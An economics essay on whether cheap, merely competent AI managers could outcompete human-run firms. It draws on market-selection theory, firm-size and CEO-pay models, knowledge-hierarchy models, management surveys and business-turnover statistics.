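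The model implies that an AI told to pay owners as much as possible will run a leaner firm than an AI told to keep the business alive. After many years, the surviving AI-run firms might therefore mostly be those that hoard their earnings rather than pay them out to owners.

### Patience and investors

Which firms survive also depends on how patient their owners are. *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) first considers firms that can grow only by reinvesting their own earnings. If two owners are equally patient, the firm that consistently earns a higher return drives out the other, which supports Friedman. In general, though, the owner with the higher βR wins, where R is what a dollar invested in the firm becomes after a year and β is the weight the owner gives to next year compared with this year.

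Suppose a gifted manager turns each dollar into $1.10, but the firm's owner likes to spend and has a β of 0.90, so the product is 0.99. At another firm, a competent AI manager turns each dollar into $1.06, but the owner has a β of 0.95, so the product is about 1.01. The AI-run firm is less profitable, but its share of the two firms' combined capital will approach 100%. A patient owner can therefore make up for an ordinary manager, although a patient owner could also hire a gifted one.

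Selection works differently when firms can raise money from investors. If all investors forecast correctly, nobody funds badly run firms, so there are none for competition to eliminate. If investors disagree, some will back firms that do not maximise profit, and those firms can last as long as their backers have money. Blume and Easley give examples in which the mistaken investors' wealth grows. Investors who are too enthusiastic about AI could therefore keep unprofitable AI-run firms open for years, and investors who distrust AI could do the same for human-run firms.

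Whether such investors eventually lose their money depends on what they can trade. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, studied complete markets, in which people can trade in advance on every possible future event. In these markets, survival depends only on patience and beliefs, and among equally patient people the market favours those who can learn the truth. This may not hold in incomplete markets, where people's attitudes to risk and spending can also decide who survives. Real markets are incomplete. For example, nobody sells a contract that pays out if a particular wholesaler loses its biggest customer. An AI that forecasts better than its rivals therefore has an advantage, but theory does not guarantee that it will outlast them.

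### How fast the AI-run share could grow

Suppose AI-run firms do have some advantage. How quickly they could take over a market depends on how much faster they grow. Let A be the yearly sales of AI-run firms and H those of human-run firms, growing at rates g<sub>A</sub> and g<sub>H</sub>. These rates include new firms opening and old ones closing. The AI-run share is s = A/(A + H), and differentiating it gives

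$$\frac{ds}{dt} = \frac{g_A A(A+H) - A(g_A A + g_H H)}{(A+H)^2} = \frac{AH}{(A+H)^2}(g_A - g_H) = s(1-s)(g_A - g_H)$$

AI-run firms' share, s, rises slowly when it is tiny, because there are few AI-run firms to grow, and when it is close to 1, because few human-run firms are left to displace. The share therefore follows an S-shaped curve and rises fastest at 50%.

If the gap in growth rates stays constant, the ratio A/H grows exponentially at the rate g<sub>A</sub> − g<sub>H</sub>. For A's share to rise from 1% to 50%, the ratio must rise from 1/99 to 1, which takes ln 99 ≈ 4.6 divided by the gap. That is about 92 years with a gap of 5 percentage points a year, and about 15 years with a gap of 30 points.

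| Yearly growth advantage | From 1% to 10% | From 1% to 50% | From 1% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 48 years | 92 years | 136 years |
| 10 points | 24 years | 46 years | 68 years |
| 30 points | 8 years | 15 years | 23 years |

A small advantage therefore hardly matters on the timescale of most AI forecasts. It could easily disappear before it had a visible effect, since today's AI managers will be obsolete long before 92 years have passed. A 30-point advantage would transform a market within a working life, but only if AI-run firms kept it while their sales grew 99-fold relative to everyone else's. How large an advantage is plausible depends mainly on how much AI managers save.

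The equation also leaves out firms that change managers without changing hands or closing. Suppose AI-run and human-run firms grow equally fast, but 5% of the remaining human-run firms switch to AI management each year. Then

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = 0.05(1-s)$$

and the share goes from 1% to 50% in about 14 years. Modest rates of adoption and purchase can therefore do as much as an enormous growth advantage, because they do not have to wait for a small group of newcomers to multiply.

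Equations of the first kind are called replicator dynamics, and economists borrowed them from biology. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, complain that papers on how people learn from each other in markets often use the replicator dynamic "simply because it is there". The complaint is fair here too, since assuming a constant gap is convenient, but the real gap would change as prices fell and rivals responded. Some markets also settle very slowly. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes work by Carroll and Harrison in which weaker strategies often survived because they had gained an early foothold, as human-run incumbents have almost everywhere.

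Luck can also make selection favour less skilled firms. In a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, which the same introduction summarises, performance depends on skill and on luck that carries over from one period to the next. If luck is occasionally extreme, the firms with the very best results are increasingly the lucky ones, and selection can work against the most skilled. A market could then fill with mediocre AI-run firms even if they had no cost advantage, or it could eliminate good ones.

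### Why successful firms do not take over

In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the essayist Gwern Branwen asks why, if competition rewards good management, one superbly run company has not replaced all the others. Evolution by natural selection requires variation, selection and replication. Firms vary, and markets select among them, but firms cannot replicate. A bacterium divides into two nearly identical bacteria, but a large company's new division may lack whatever made the parent successful, because companies consist of people and have no DNA to copy. A company may not even be able to preserve what made it successful over time, which would explain why successful companies so often become sluggish.

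Bankruptcy also gives little information about which decisions were bad. A company makes millions of decisions about staff, products and premises, and Gwern compares its eventual failure or survival to a single bit of feedback that has to be divided among them all. When a wholesaler closes, nobody can be sure whether the cause was the accountant, the location or a new regulation. Markets can still show what works, because many firms try different approaches, but the process is slow and expensive.

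Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, makes the same objection with numbers. A gene that gives a 3% advantage needs about 768 generations to spread through a population, which is possible because DNA copies with only about one error per hundred million bases. If a company's great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble it, the effects of selection more than four generations ago have faded. Yudkowsky concludes that the complex features of companies come mostly from the people who design them, with a little filtering by bankruptcy. AI managers also seem likely to improve mainly because developers train better models, and only slightly because badly managed AI-run shops close.

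One reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that companies do not need offspring, since a successful idea can spread by imitation. Alchian had likewise treated imitation as the economic counterpart of heredity. Another reader answered that very few American manufacturers had taken up statistical quality control, even though its advocates had promoted it since the 1930s. Schumpeter's chain stores support the objection better, because a chain opens hundreds of similar branches. But a chain copies what it can put in a manual, such as layouts and supplier contracts, and a good branch manager's judgment is hard to write down.

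Breeders of animals and plants have a formula that shows what poor copying costs:

$$\text{response} = \text{heritability} \times \text{selection differential}$$

The selection differential is how far the chosen parents exceed the average. Heritability is the fraction of that lead that passes to their offspring, and the response is the improvement in the next generation. For example, a hundred wholesalers might have an average profit margin of 4%. The best ten average 9%, a lead of 5 points, and only they open new branches. If heritability is 0.2, the new branches will average 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 5%, so the response is 1 point and the other 4 points of the lead are lost.

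### What copying AI managers would change

Dwarkesh builds on Gwern's argument and claims that AI removes the obstacle. A company could copy an AI employee with its skills and tacit knowledge. It could also copy a team whose members work well together, and set a thousand copies to work on different projects. Someone who is good at starting hardware companies can run only a few at once, whereas an AI with the same talent could start a hundred. Dwarkesh expects firms made up entirely of AI to evolve in a way that human firms cannot, with profit and loss as the final test.

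In the breeders' formula, this means raising heritability from 0.2 towards 1. If everything behind the best wholesalers' 5-point lead could be copied, their new branches would average 9% instead of 5%. Copying only the manager would achieve less, because part of the lead comes from luck, a good site or loyal customers. If the manager accounts for half of the lead, perfect copies of the manager would bring the new branches to 6.5%. Dwarkesh himself expects some things to remain hard to copy. For example, a carmaker could hire or clone engineers as good as a rival's without getting the rival's driving data.

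Copies of a merely competent AI manager are just as cheap to run as the original, so a firm could have the full cost advantage in every new branch, even though the AI's judgment is no better than that of rival managers.

Exact copying also leaves selection with no inherited differences to act on in the second round. Once every wholesaler uses the same AI manager, the remaining differences in profit come from luck and location, which new branches do not inherit. The heritability of the lead drops to zero, and so does the response to selection. Yudkowsky makes a similar point with Price's equation, a general formula for selection, in which the average of some characteristic changes by its covariance with relative reproductive success. Exact copies do not differ, so the covariance is zero. Alchian thought firms sometimes innovate by accident when they imitate each other badly, and exact copying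 would prevent this. Dwarkesh expects millions of AIs to produce more innovations, partly through deliberate experiments. They might, but somebody would have to pay for the experiments and accept that many would fail.

The correlated mistakes that Hadfield and Koh warned of are the more immediate danger. Suppose each of a thousand wholesalers has a 2% chance every year of making a ruinous decision. If their managers err independently, about twenty fail each year. If they all use one AI manager that makes the same mistake everywhere, there is a 2% chance each year that all thousand fail, and otherwise none do. The average number of failures is the same, but the chance of losing every AI-run wholesaler at some point in 15 years is about 26%. With a 30-point growth advantage, the AI-run share would take that long to rise from 1% to 50%.

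Real copies would be less uniform, because they would have different customers and different records to learn from. A mistake that ruined one shop might do no harm in another. A developer who found the mistake in time could also correct it in every copy at once, which nobody can do with a thousand human managers. Owners could protect themselves by renting models from different suppliers, although those models may still share weaknesses if their developers trained them on similar data.

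## Economic models: when a cheaper, less able manager wins

An AI manager's low cost can make up for worse decisions, but how much worse depends mainly on the size of the firm.

### One wholesaler's accounts

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bicycle-parts wholesaler earns a yearly surplus of S before paying for management and $60,000 in fixed costs, such as rent. A good human manager costs $120,000 a year. An AI manager costs $20,000, including the time someone spends checking on it, but its worse decisions lose 10% of S.

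If S is $200,000, the firm makes a profit of $20,000 under the human manager and $100,000 under the AI. The AI's worse decisions cost $20,000, but it saves $100,000 on management.

Profits like these attract newcomers. If anyone can found an AI-run wholesaler, people will keep doing so and cutting prices until AI-run firms only break even. They break even when 90% of S equals the $80,000 spent on rent and AI, which means S has fallen to about $88,900. A firm that still pays its manager $120,000 then loses about $91,100 a year. A founder who manages the firm herself could keep it open, but only by living on about $28,900 a year.

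If each wholesaler sells $2 million of parts a year, prices have to fall only about 5.6% to do this. Cheap management could therefore put a well-run firm out of business even if the gap is narrower than the one that ruined Schumpeter's shopkeepers.

In general, let *w* be the human manager's pay, *c* the cost of the AI and *ℓ* the share of the surplus that the AI loses. The AI is the more profitable choice if

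$$\ell S < w - c$$

With the wholesaler's numbers, this holds for any surplus below $1 million.

| Surplus S | Human manager's pay | Profit with human manager | Profit with AI manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| $88,900 | $120,000 | −$91,100 | about $0 |
| $200,000 | $120,000 | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| $1 million | $120,000 | $820,000 | $820,000 |
| $50 million | $2 million | $47.94 million | $44.92 million |

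The company in the last row should keep its $2 million executive, because the AI would lose it $5 million a year. Installing the AI there would be worthwhile only if it lost less than about 4% of the surplus.

The result for small firms depends most on free entry. If newcomers need a licence, a scarce warehouse or years to earn customers' trust, S may stop falling well above $88,900, and a human-run firm still makes a profit whenever S is above $180,000. The result also depends on customers being willing to change suppliers over a 5.6% difference in price.

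The kind of mistake matters too. A firm can easily absorb a steady 10% loss, but if the AI also had a 10% chance each year of making an $800,000 mistake, the added expected cost of $80,000 a year would eliminate its entire advantage at a surplus of $200,000.

Established firms may also close more slowly than the arithmetic implies. Suppose $40,000 of the founder's yearly fixed costs comes from spreading out what she already spent on shelving and cannot get back. Until the shelving wears out, she can ignore that cost and take home about $68,900 instead of $28,900. She could also rent the same AI herself, and then the wholesaler would change managers without closing.

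### How much cheaper AI would help

If the wholesaler's $20,000 paid only for computing, and computing became 20 times cheaper, the AI would cost $1,000 a year. AI-run firms could then break even at a surplus of about $67,800, which would put more pressure on human-run rivals. But the surplus up to which the AI is the better choice would rise only slightly, from $1 million to $1.19 million. Halving the AI's losses from 10% to 5%, with its cost still at $20,000, would raise that limit to $2 million. Once AI costs much less than a salary, improving its decisions widens the range of firms that should use it far more than cutting its price further does.

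Some of the $20,000 also pays for a person to check the AI, which would not get cheaper when computing does. If checking costs $15,000 and computing $5,000, the total falls only to $15,250.

### Who stops managing

The human manager's $120,000 also needs explaining, since a manager about to lose her job could offer to work for less. *On the Size Distribution of Business Firms* (Lucas, 1978) models managers' earnings and firm sizes together, as results of how an economy divides people into managers and employees.

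In this model, people differ in managerial talent. Each firm consists of one manager and the labour and capital she directs, and a more talented manager produces more with the same resources. Her span of control is limited, so each additional employee adds less output than the one before. The most talented people become managers because they earn more than they would as employees. The least talented manager, called the marginal manager, would earn the same in either role and so is indifferent between them.

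A simplified version without capital is enough to show what AI could do. Suppose a manager with talent *t* and *n* employees produces *t* × *n*<sup>0.8</sup>. She hires until another employee would add no more than the wage *w*, so that

$$n = \left(\frac{0.8\,t}{w}\right)^5 \qquad \text{and her earnings are} \qquad \frac{wn}{4}$$

If the wage is $40,000, the marginal manager has four employees and earns $40,000. A manager about 25% more talented has twelve employees and earns $120,000, like the manager of the wholesaler.

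The model can then add an unlimited supply of AI managers at $20,000 each, all as talented as a person who would have eight employees. An AI-run firm has $80,000 left after paying its staff, or $60,000 in profit after paying for the AI. Investors start more and more of these firms, which compete for staff and bid up wages until they reach about $56,600 and the profit is gone. In this version of the model, that 41% rise in wages cuts the amount left after paying staff to a quarter of its earlier level for every manager, human or AI.

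The wholesaler's manager is about 8% more talented than the AI. But managing now earns her only $30,000, while she could get $56,600 as an employee, so she stops managing. A person stays in management only if her talent exceeds the AI's by a factor of at least

$$\left(\frac{w}{c}\right)^{1/5}$$

where *c* is again the cost of the AI. With these numbers the factor is 1.23, so the people who stay are those who used to have about 23 employees or more. Everyone below that level leaves management, including many who are better at it than the AI. The AI displaces them because their time has another valuable use, while another copy of the AI costs only $20,000.

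Here too, AI-run firms could be numerous but small. They would have only one or two employees on average, while every remaining human-run firm would have at least four.

The 41% pay rise for employees is the least believable part of the model. It happens because the model assumes that the AI can manage but cannot do anybody else's job, and that the number of people available for work is fixed. The model is also unrealistic for large companies, since it implies that a manager with 10,000 employees earned $100 million a year before AI arrived.

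### Why large firms keep expensive managers

In a large firm, a slightly better manager can be worth a great deal. The economist Sherwin Rosen explained why in 1982. A chief executive's talent affects the work at every level below her through the chain of command, so a better one raises the firm's output by more than the difference in ability.

The same multiplication would make a mediocre AI costly in a tall hierarchy. If an AI were 5% worse than the human managers in each of three layers, and the losses multiplied, the firm would lose about 14% of its output. A small wholesaler with a single manager would lose 5%.

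In *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (2008), Gabaix and Landier estimated how much chief executives' talent matters. They argued that models in which talent determines firm size, like Lucas's, get the relationship between pay and size wrong. In their model, firms of different sizes compete for chief executives. A given amount of talent raises any firm's earnings by the same percentage, so it adds more dollars at a larger firm, and the best executives end up in the largest firms.

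The differences in talent turned out to be tiny. Replacing the 250th best chief executive with the best would raise the firm's value by only 0.016%, yet the best earns more than six times as much. A 0.016% gain is worth $80 million to a company valued at $500 billion, but only $160 to a wholesaler valued at $1 million.

This model predates AI managers, but it is easy to add them. Pay in the model builds up step by step from the least talented chief executive. At each step, an executive earns more than the next one down by the value that her extra talent adds to a firm of that rank. Suppose an unlimited number of AIs, each costing *c*, are as good as the executive ranked *k*. The steps below *k* no longer count, and the pay of an executive ranked *n*, above the AI, changes from *w*(*n*) to

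$$w(n) - w(k) + c$$

If the AI matched the 250th-best executive and cost almost nothing, every firm below the top 250 or so would use it. The largest firms would keep their human executives but pay them less, though the best executive would lose less than a sixth of her pay. An AI that matched only an ordinary manager would have almost no effect at the top, where better human executives would still be worth their pay, but it could take over management of the much larger number of firms below its rank.

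Gabaix and Landier also report that in the 500 largest firms, chief executives' pay was about 0.5% of earnings between 1992 and 2003. A typical company in that group would therefore have lost money by replacing its chief executive with even a free AI if the AI reduced earnings by more than about 0.5%. The 10% loss in the wholesaler example is about twenty times that threshold.

Some economists think that chief executives are overpaid because they have power over their boards. If so, the pay of a $2 million executive is a poor guide to what a company would lose without her, and an AI could be worth using in larger firms than this model implies. Gabaix and Landier doubted that such power explained most of the rise in pay since 1980, because the average American chief executive would have to be "stealing" about 80% of her pay.

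Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat later checked the theory against newer data in *CEO Pay and Firm Size*. Between 2007 and 2009, the value of firms fell by 17% and chief executives' pay by 28%. In the next two years, value rose by 19% and pay by 22%. This fits the theory that pay follows the size of the firm. It is weaker evidence that the executives were worth the money, because boards that were generous in good years could have produced a similar pattern.

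### When AI can also do the employees' work

An AI that can manage a wholesaler can probably do some of the office work there too. Models of "knowledge hierarchies" suit this case because they describe both managers and workers by their ability to solve problems. *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2014) surveys these models. An expert can reuse her knowledge, but her time is limited, so a firm has less knowledgeable people handle routine work and bring her only the problems they cannot solve. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, wrote in 1924 that routine details never reached him.

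Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, added AI to such a model. Each person has some level of knowledge *z* between 0 and 1, which is the share of problems she can solve alone. A solved problem produces one unit of output. A worker who is stuck can ask a manager, and each question takes up a fraction *h* of the manager's time, whether or not she knows the answer. A manager can therefore support

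$$n = \frac{1}{h(1-z)}$$

workers with knowledge *z*. If each question takes 10% of her time and the workers can solve 60% of their problems alone, she can support 25 of them.

In the model, one unit of computing power runs one AI agent, and all agents have the same fixed knowledge. An agent can work alone, work under a human manager, or manage human workers. No firm puts an AI manager over AI workers, because the manager would have no knowledge that the workers lacked. Fully automated firms exist, but each consists of a single agent working alone, without a manager.

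Ide and Talamàs (2024, April version) found that an AI manager is "necessarily the least knowledgeable manager in the economy". People who know less than the AI become workers, because they often get stuck and gain most from help, so all the remaining human managers know more than the AI. The AI may still be better than many of the people who managed before it arrived. AI managers help the least knowledgeable workers, and if firms also use AI as workers, the most knowledgeable humans supervise those AI workers.

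Suppose the AI can solve 85% of problems and each question takes half a manager's time. One AI can then manage two people who could solve nothing alone. Together they produce 1.7 units. Renting the AI costs 0.85, and each worker earns 0.425.

The rent is high because the AI could produce 0.85 working alone, and nobody will rent it out for less. This seriously weakens the premise that AI management is cheap. An AI may cost a few cents to run, but if computing power is scarce and it could earn $50,000 a year doing something else, a wholesaler has to pay about $50,000 a year for its AI manager.

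The rent would fall if computing power became so plentiful that it ran out of profitable uses. Ide and Talamàs worked out this case in a May 2024 version of their paper. AI becomes free, and everybody who knows less than the AI loses their job. The most knowledgeable people still have work, solving the problems that the AI cannot. This resembles the claim that competent AI could take over most management without replacing the best managers, but it requires far more computing power than the main model does.

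Later versions call managers "solvers", which is more accurate because these people answer questions but don't decide what business the firm should be in, and the model doesn't specify where its opportunities come from. The finding about the least knowledgeable manager still holds.

Ide and Talamàs compare AI that can work on its own with AI that can only give advice, whether for technical reasons or because of regulation. This comparison is central to a December 2024 version of their paper and remains in the May 2025 version. Total output is lower with advice-only AI, because some computing power sits idle. But the least knowledgeable people earn more, because they get cheap help from an AI that cannot compete for their jobs. The most knowledgeable people earn more when AI can work on its own, because they can then supervise it.

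Ide and Talamàs also find that the same AI can have opposite effects in different countries. If it knows only as much as an ordinary worker, it takes over routine work and some people move up into problem-solving roles. If it knows as much as the existing problem solvers, firms always use it as a solver, and the weakest human solvers move down into routine work. Where people know less, a less knowledgeable AI can match the existing solvers. Merely competent AI might therefore take over more management in poorer countries than in richer ones, if firms there can get the computing power.

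The model compares an economy before AI with one that has fully adjusted to it. Firms earn no profit in either economy, and once AI arrives, they can all rent it on the same terms. The model can therefore show which people would stop managing, but not whether their firms would adopt AI or lose to newcomers.

### One human manager for many firms

So far, each firm has had either a human manager or an AI. But a good human manager might oversee several AI-run wholesalers and catch the worst mistakes in each.

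*AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026) examines what limits the number of people a manager can supervise. In its model, AI takes over routine coordination, so each manager can supervise more people. But some important decisions still need a person, and they take up at least a fraction *f* of the manager's time for each person she supervises. She therefore cannot supervise more than 1/*f* people, however cheap AI becomes. If *f* is 5%, the limit is 20 people.

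The same reasoning applies to a manager who supervises shops. Suppose she still earns $120,000, divides her time among several wholesalers, and prevents the entire 10% loss. Each wholesaler pays $20,000 for its AI, plus an equal share of her salary. With 14 wholesalers, each breaks even at a surplus of about $88,600, just below the $88,900 that a wholesaler with only an AI needs. If she prevents only half of the loss, she has to cover more than 27 wholesalers before having both her and an AI beats having only an AI.

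If each shop needs less than about 7% of a good manager's attention, competition could favour AI-run firms that use a little of a human manager's time over those that use none. Most managers would still lose their jobs, because one person would do the work of 14.

### Industries that leave strategy to AI

In the wholesaler example, prices fall to the break-even point because all the firms sell the same parts in the same way. Firms whose AI also chose their strategy might end up doing different things.

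*When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, published in *Strategy Science*, models an industry in which every firm leaves its strategy to its own AI agent. Each agent chooses from perhaps trillions of possible business models. It predicts how each would do over a limited number of years, picks one, sees the results of only that one, and updates its predictions.

Each agent eventually settles on the strategy it predicts will do best, and it predicts that strategy's results almost perfectly. But it may be wrong about strategies it has never tried, and nothing will correct those errors. Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium.

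For example, the bicycle wholesaler's AI might correctly predict a profit of $100,000 from selling to shops, but predict only $60,000 from selling directly to cyclists when the true figure is $150,000. It would keep selling to shops, and its forecasts would look good because each year's profit would match them.

Profits in such an industry can stay high even if all the firms use identical AI, because firms have good reasons not to copy each other. One wholesaler might specialise in racing parts and another in children's bikes. Human-run firms would then face less competitive pressure than the wholesaler example implies, since AI-run firms would not necessarily cut prices until nobody made a profit.

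But strategies also stop changing, and new business models become rare long before the agents have tried everything in their catalogues. A human manager can restart the search by adding a business model to the catalogue. However, managers have little reason to do so while profits are high, because more experiments would risk those profits.

The model gives the agents enormous catalogues and almost unlimited data, but it simply assumes that humans can notice what is missing from a catalogue and that AI cannot. An AI that could invent a business model from outside its catalogue would remove the need for a human. People also get stuck this way. The paper cites earlier research on managers who invested too little in improving their processes because they learned only from what they had already tried.

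If AI-run firms did get stuck, they would be vulnerable to the kind of competitor Schumpeter had in mind. A human founder who tried selling directly to cyclists could take customers from a whole industry of AI-run wholesalers. Competition might then put AI in charge of familiar kinds of business while people kept founding new ones, at least until AI-run firms copied those new businesses.

### Chief executives who consult AI in private

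Large companies have the strongest reasons to keep human executives, but those executives can use AI too. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, Ferreira and Li (2026) model how this affects the relationship between a chief executive and the board.

In the model, the chief executive looks for deals and must judge whether each one would create value. If she cannot tell, she can ask the board for help, but asking suggests that she may not be very able and so makes the board more likely to replace her. Shareholders still want her to ask, so they choose a board that is somewhat friendly to her and will sometimes keep her even when a better replacement is available.

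AI gives the manager another source of advice. She can consult it privately and at almost no cost, and the board never learns that she needed help. To persuade her to keep talking to the board, the shareholders have to make it even friendlier. She is then less likely to lose her job, so they can pay her less.

AI raises the firm's value for shareholders if it makes the chief executive more skilled, but lowers it if it solves problems in place of the board, because weak executives then stay longer. In the second case the executive is no better off either, because lower pay cancels out her greater job security. Directors can also use AI, but this reverses the effects on monitoring and pay only if it improves their skills considerably more than the chief executive's.

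Ferreira and Li assume that no AI can do the chief executive's whole job, so their model cannot show when a company would replace her with one. It suggests, though, that AI could make human executives harder to replace. A chief executive who uses AI costs less than before, so replacing her saves less. She also answers to a friendlier board. She might therefore keep her job even after an AI could do it better, particularly in a large company whose rivals are slow to take its customers.

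## Records of past firms: uneven management and slow replacement

An AI manager does not have to be very good to match the managers many firms already have. Firms in the same industry differ enormously in how much they get out of their staff and equipment, and some of the worst stay open for years. Merely competent AI could therefore be good enough to run many firms, but if badly run firms can survive this long, competition may be slow to replace their managers with AI.

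### How uneven firms are

Economists often compare firms by total factor productivity, which is how much a firm produces from a given amount of labour, equipment and materials. According to Syverson's survey *What Determines Productivity?* (2010), in the average US manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile produces 1.92 times as much as one at the 10th percentile from the same inputs. In China and India the ratio is more than five. The gaps also last, with a plant typically keeping 60 to 80% of its lead over the rest of its industry from one year to the next. If the lead kept shrinking at that rate, 8% to 33% of it would be left after five years.

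Bad management is an obvious possible cause, but it was hard to measure until Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen began what became the World Management Survey. Their 2007 study, *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries*, covered more than 700 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. Interviewers telephoned plant managers, asked open questions about 18 management practices, such as monitoring output, setting targets and rewarding performance, and scored each practice from 1 to 5. For tracking performance, a firm that checks its production figures haphazardly scores 1, and a firm that follows them continuously and shares them with its staff scores 5.

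The managers did not know that the interviewers were scoring them, and nobody discussed the firm's finances. When different interviewers called more than 60 of the firms a second time, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.73. Syverson reports that firms with higher scores were also more productive, grew faster and were more likely to survive. This suggests that the scores measured more than fashion, although Bloom and Van Reenen took their idea of good practice largely from management consultants.

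Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of management quality was associated with a productivity gain of 3.2 to 7.5%. If the same held for the bicycle-parts wholesaler with sales of $2 million, the gain would be worth between $64,000 and $150,000 a year. The AI manager in the earlier example saved $100,000 a year on salary, so for a firm that small, the saving could be worth about as much as moving from fairly bad to fairly good management.

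*What Drives Differences in Management?* (Brynjolfsson, Foster and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 32,000 American plants and found that management accounted for about a fifth of the spread in productivity, about as much as research and development and twice as much as information technology. The rest has other causes, so most of the spread would remain even if an AI ran every plant in an industry equally well.

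They also found that 40% of the variation in management was between plants of the same firm. A company that runs one plant well often fails to run its next one the same way, even though it has good reason to. This is probably the best evidence in the surveys for the value of a manager that owners can copy.

Britain and France had lower average management scores than the United States and Germany, mainly because they had more very badly managed firms. Bloom and Van Reenen later extended the survey to nearly 6,000 firms in 17 countries, where the average American firm scored about 3.3 and the average Indian firm about 2.7. India also had far more firms near the bottom of the scale. A competent AI manager would have the most to offer firms like these.

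But the survey asked plant managers about daily operations. It reveals little about whether firms enter the right markets or make the right investments, so its evidence of a low bar is limited to routine management.

### A trial in Indian textile plants

Bloom and four colleagues ran a randomised trial, reported in *Does Management Matter?* (2013), to test whether good management practices themselves help, since well-run firms might adopt them simply because they can afford to. They recruited 17 textile firms near Mumbai with about 270 employees each. Many of the plants kept few records, stored yarn in disorderly heaps and repaired looms only after they broke.

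An international consulting firm spent a month diagnosing problems at every plant in the trial. The consultants stayed another four months at 14 plants, whose firms were chosen at random, and helped introduce 38 routines, such as logging each defect, tracking yarn stocks and servicing looms on a schedule. The six control plants received only the diagnosis. Productivity at the treated plants rose by 17% in the first year, and within three years their owners had opened more new plants than owners in the control group. The consulting would have cost roughly $250,000 per plant at market rates, and the researchers estimated that it raised profits by more than that every year.

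Twenty plants is a small sample, so the 17% is imprecise. Still, the consultants had no special skill at weaving, and they achieved this with ordinary record-keeping and follow-up. An AI could do much of that if the plant had sensors or somebody typed in the figures. It would have more trouble walking round the factory, noticing the heaps of yarn and persuading a sceptical owner to clear them.

Four of the researchers returned about nine years after the trial began and published the results as *Do Management Interventions Last?* (2020). The treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but still used clearly more of them than the control plants did. The practices had spread to other plants owned by the same firms, but hardly at all to other firms in the study. Two of the most common reasons firms gave for dropping a practice were that the plant manager had left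 and that the directors had no time. An AI manager would not resign, and it would have as much time as the firm could pay for. If those reasons were the real ones, AI could help firms keep good routines even if it never invented a new one.

### Why badly run firms survive

The Indian owners had passed up an investment that would have paid for itself within a year. The main reason seems to have been ignorance. Some had never heard of the practices, and others did not believe they would be profitable. The World Management Survey found similar ignorance elsewhere. Most managers gave their own firms flattering ratings that had little to do with how the firms performed. An owner who thinks her firm is well run has no reason to look for a better manager, human or AI.

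In Bloom and Van Reenen's four-country study, family firms that had passed the top job to the founder's eldest son had worse management, although family ownership by itself was not linked to worse management. About 26% of American firms with employees are family-owned, according to *Frequently Asked Questions About Small Business* (2026), from the US Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy. A founder who wants her son to have the top job will not give it to an AI just because the AI is slightly better. Competition should eventually correct her, but it may be weak. Firms in the four-country study that faced tougher competition had better management, but import tariffs protected the Indian firms from foreign rivals. Few newcomers could challenge them, because founders needed both money and trusted relatives to run the plants.

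Customers can also keep a weak firm open. Syverson (2004) pointed out that if customers could switch freely, the most productive plants would undercut the others until only equally productive plants remained. He found that productivity gaps were narrower in industries where customers could more easily substitute one firm's product for another's. Brake cables are easy to substitute, so a cheap AI-run rival threatens a firm that sells them more than it threatens a shop whose customers come for the owner's advice.

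Even with alert customers, the cost of opening a firm protects those already open. Syverson describes a model in which founders pay an entry cost *s* before they discover how productive they will be. They then start trading only if they can make a profit. People keep founding firms until the expected profit just covers the entry cost:

$$\int_{\underline{A}}^{A_u} \pi(A)\,g(A)\,dA = s$$

Here *A* is productivity, *g*(*A*) describes how likely a founder is to turn out that productive, and π(*A*) is the profit she would then make. The integral runs from the lowest productivity at which trading is worthwhile to the highest possible one. Firms of very different quality can coexist above the lower limit, because even the best firm cannot serve the whole market profitably.

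AI managers can be added to a simple version of the model. Suppose a shop costs $60,000 to open, and its founder is equally likely to prove a bad, ordinary or good manager. Bad managers never start trading, so they earn nothing. Over its lifetime, an ordinary shop earns $30,000 and a good one $150,000. Earnings average $60,000 across the three types, so founders break even overall. An ordinary shop never earns back its opening cost, but its owner keeps it open because closing would not recover the money.

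Now suppose an AI manages as well as the ordinary founder and saves $50,000 over the shop's lifetime. An AI-run shop would earn $80,000, so investors open them until falling prices cut every shop's earnings by $20,000. Nobody opens a human-run shop after that, because a human founder can expect to earn only about $47,000 on average, and opening a shop costs $60,000. But an ordinary human-run shop that is already open can still expect to earn $10,000, so it stays open. An equally good AI drives it out only if the saving is larger than the $60,000 cost of opening a new shop.

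At the bicycle wholesaler, where the AI saves $100,000 every year, an entry cost of that size would do little to protect existing firms. In trades with smaller savings or more expensive premises, AI could come to run all new firms while the old ones carried on until they closed for other reasons. How fast the handover went would then depend on how often firms close anyway.

### How fast firms turn over

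The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics* (2026), the most recent official count, reports that 323,000 new private workplaces opened in the United States in the first three months of 2026, or 3.4% of the total. In the year to June 2025, the last for which the Bureau can tell permanent closures from temporary ones, 1.2 million workplaces closed for good, or about 13%.

New workplaces are especially likely to close. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy, an average of 67.7% of those that opened between 1994 and 2022 lasted two years, 49.2% lasted five and 33.9% lasted ten. A workplace that survives five years has a 69.5% chance of surviving to ten. Wholesalers do slightly worse than most. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that 32.1% of those that opened in the year to March 2013 were still operating ten years later.

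These rates make replacement look fast. Suppose that 10% of firms close every year, that an AI-run firm takes the place of each one, and that no existing firm changes its manager. The human-run share after *t* years is 0.9<sup>*t*</sup>, which falls to one half when

$$t = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln 0.9} \approx 6.6 \text{ years}$$

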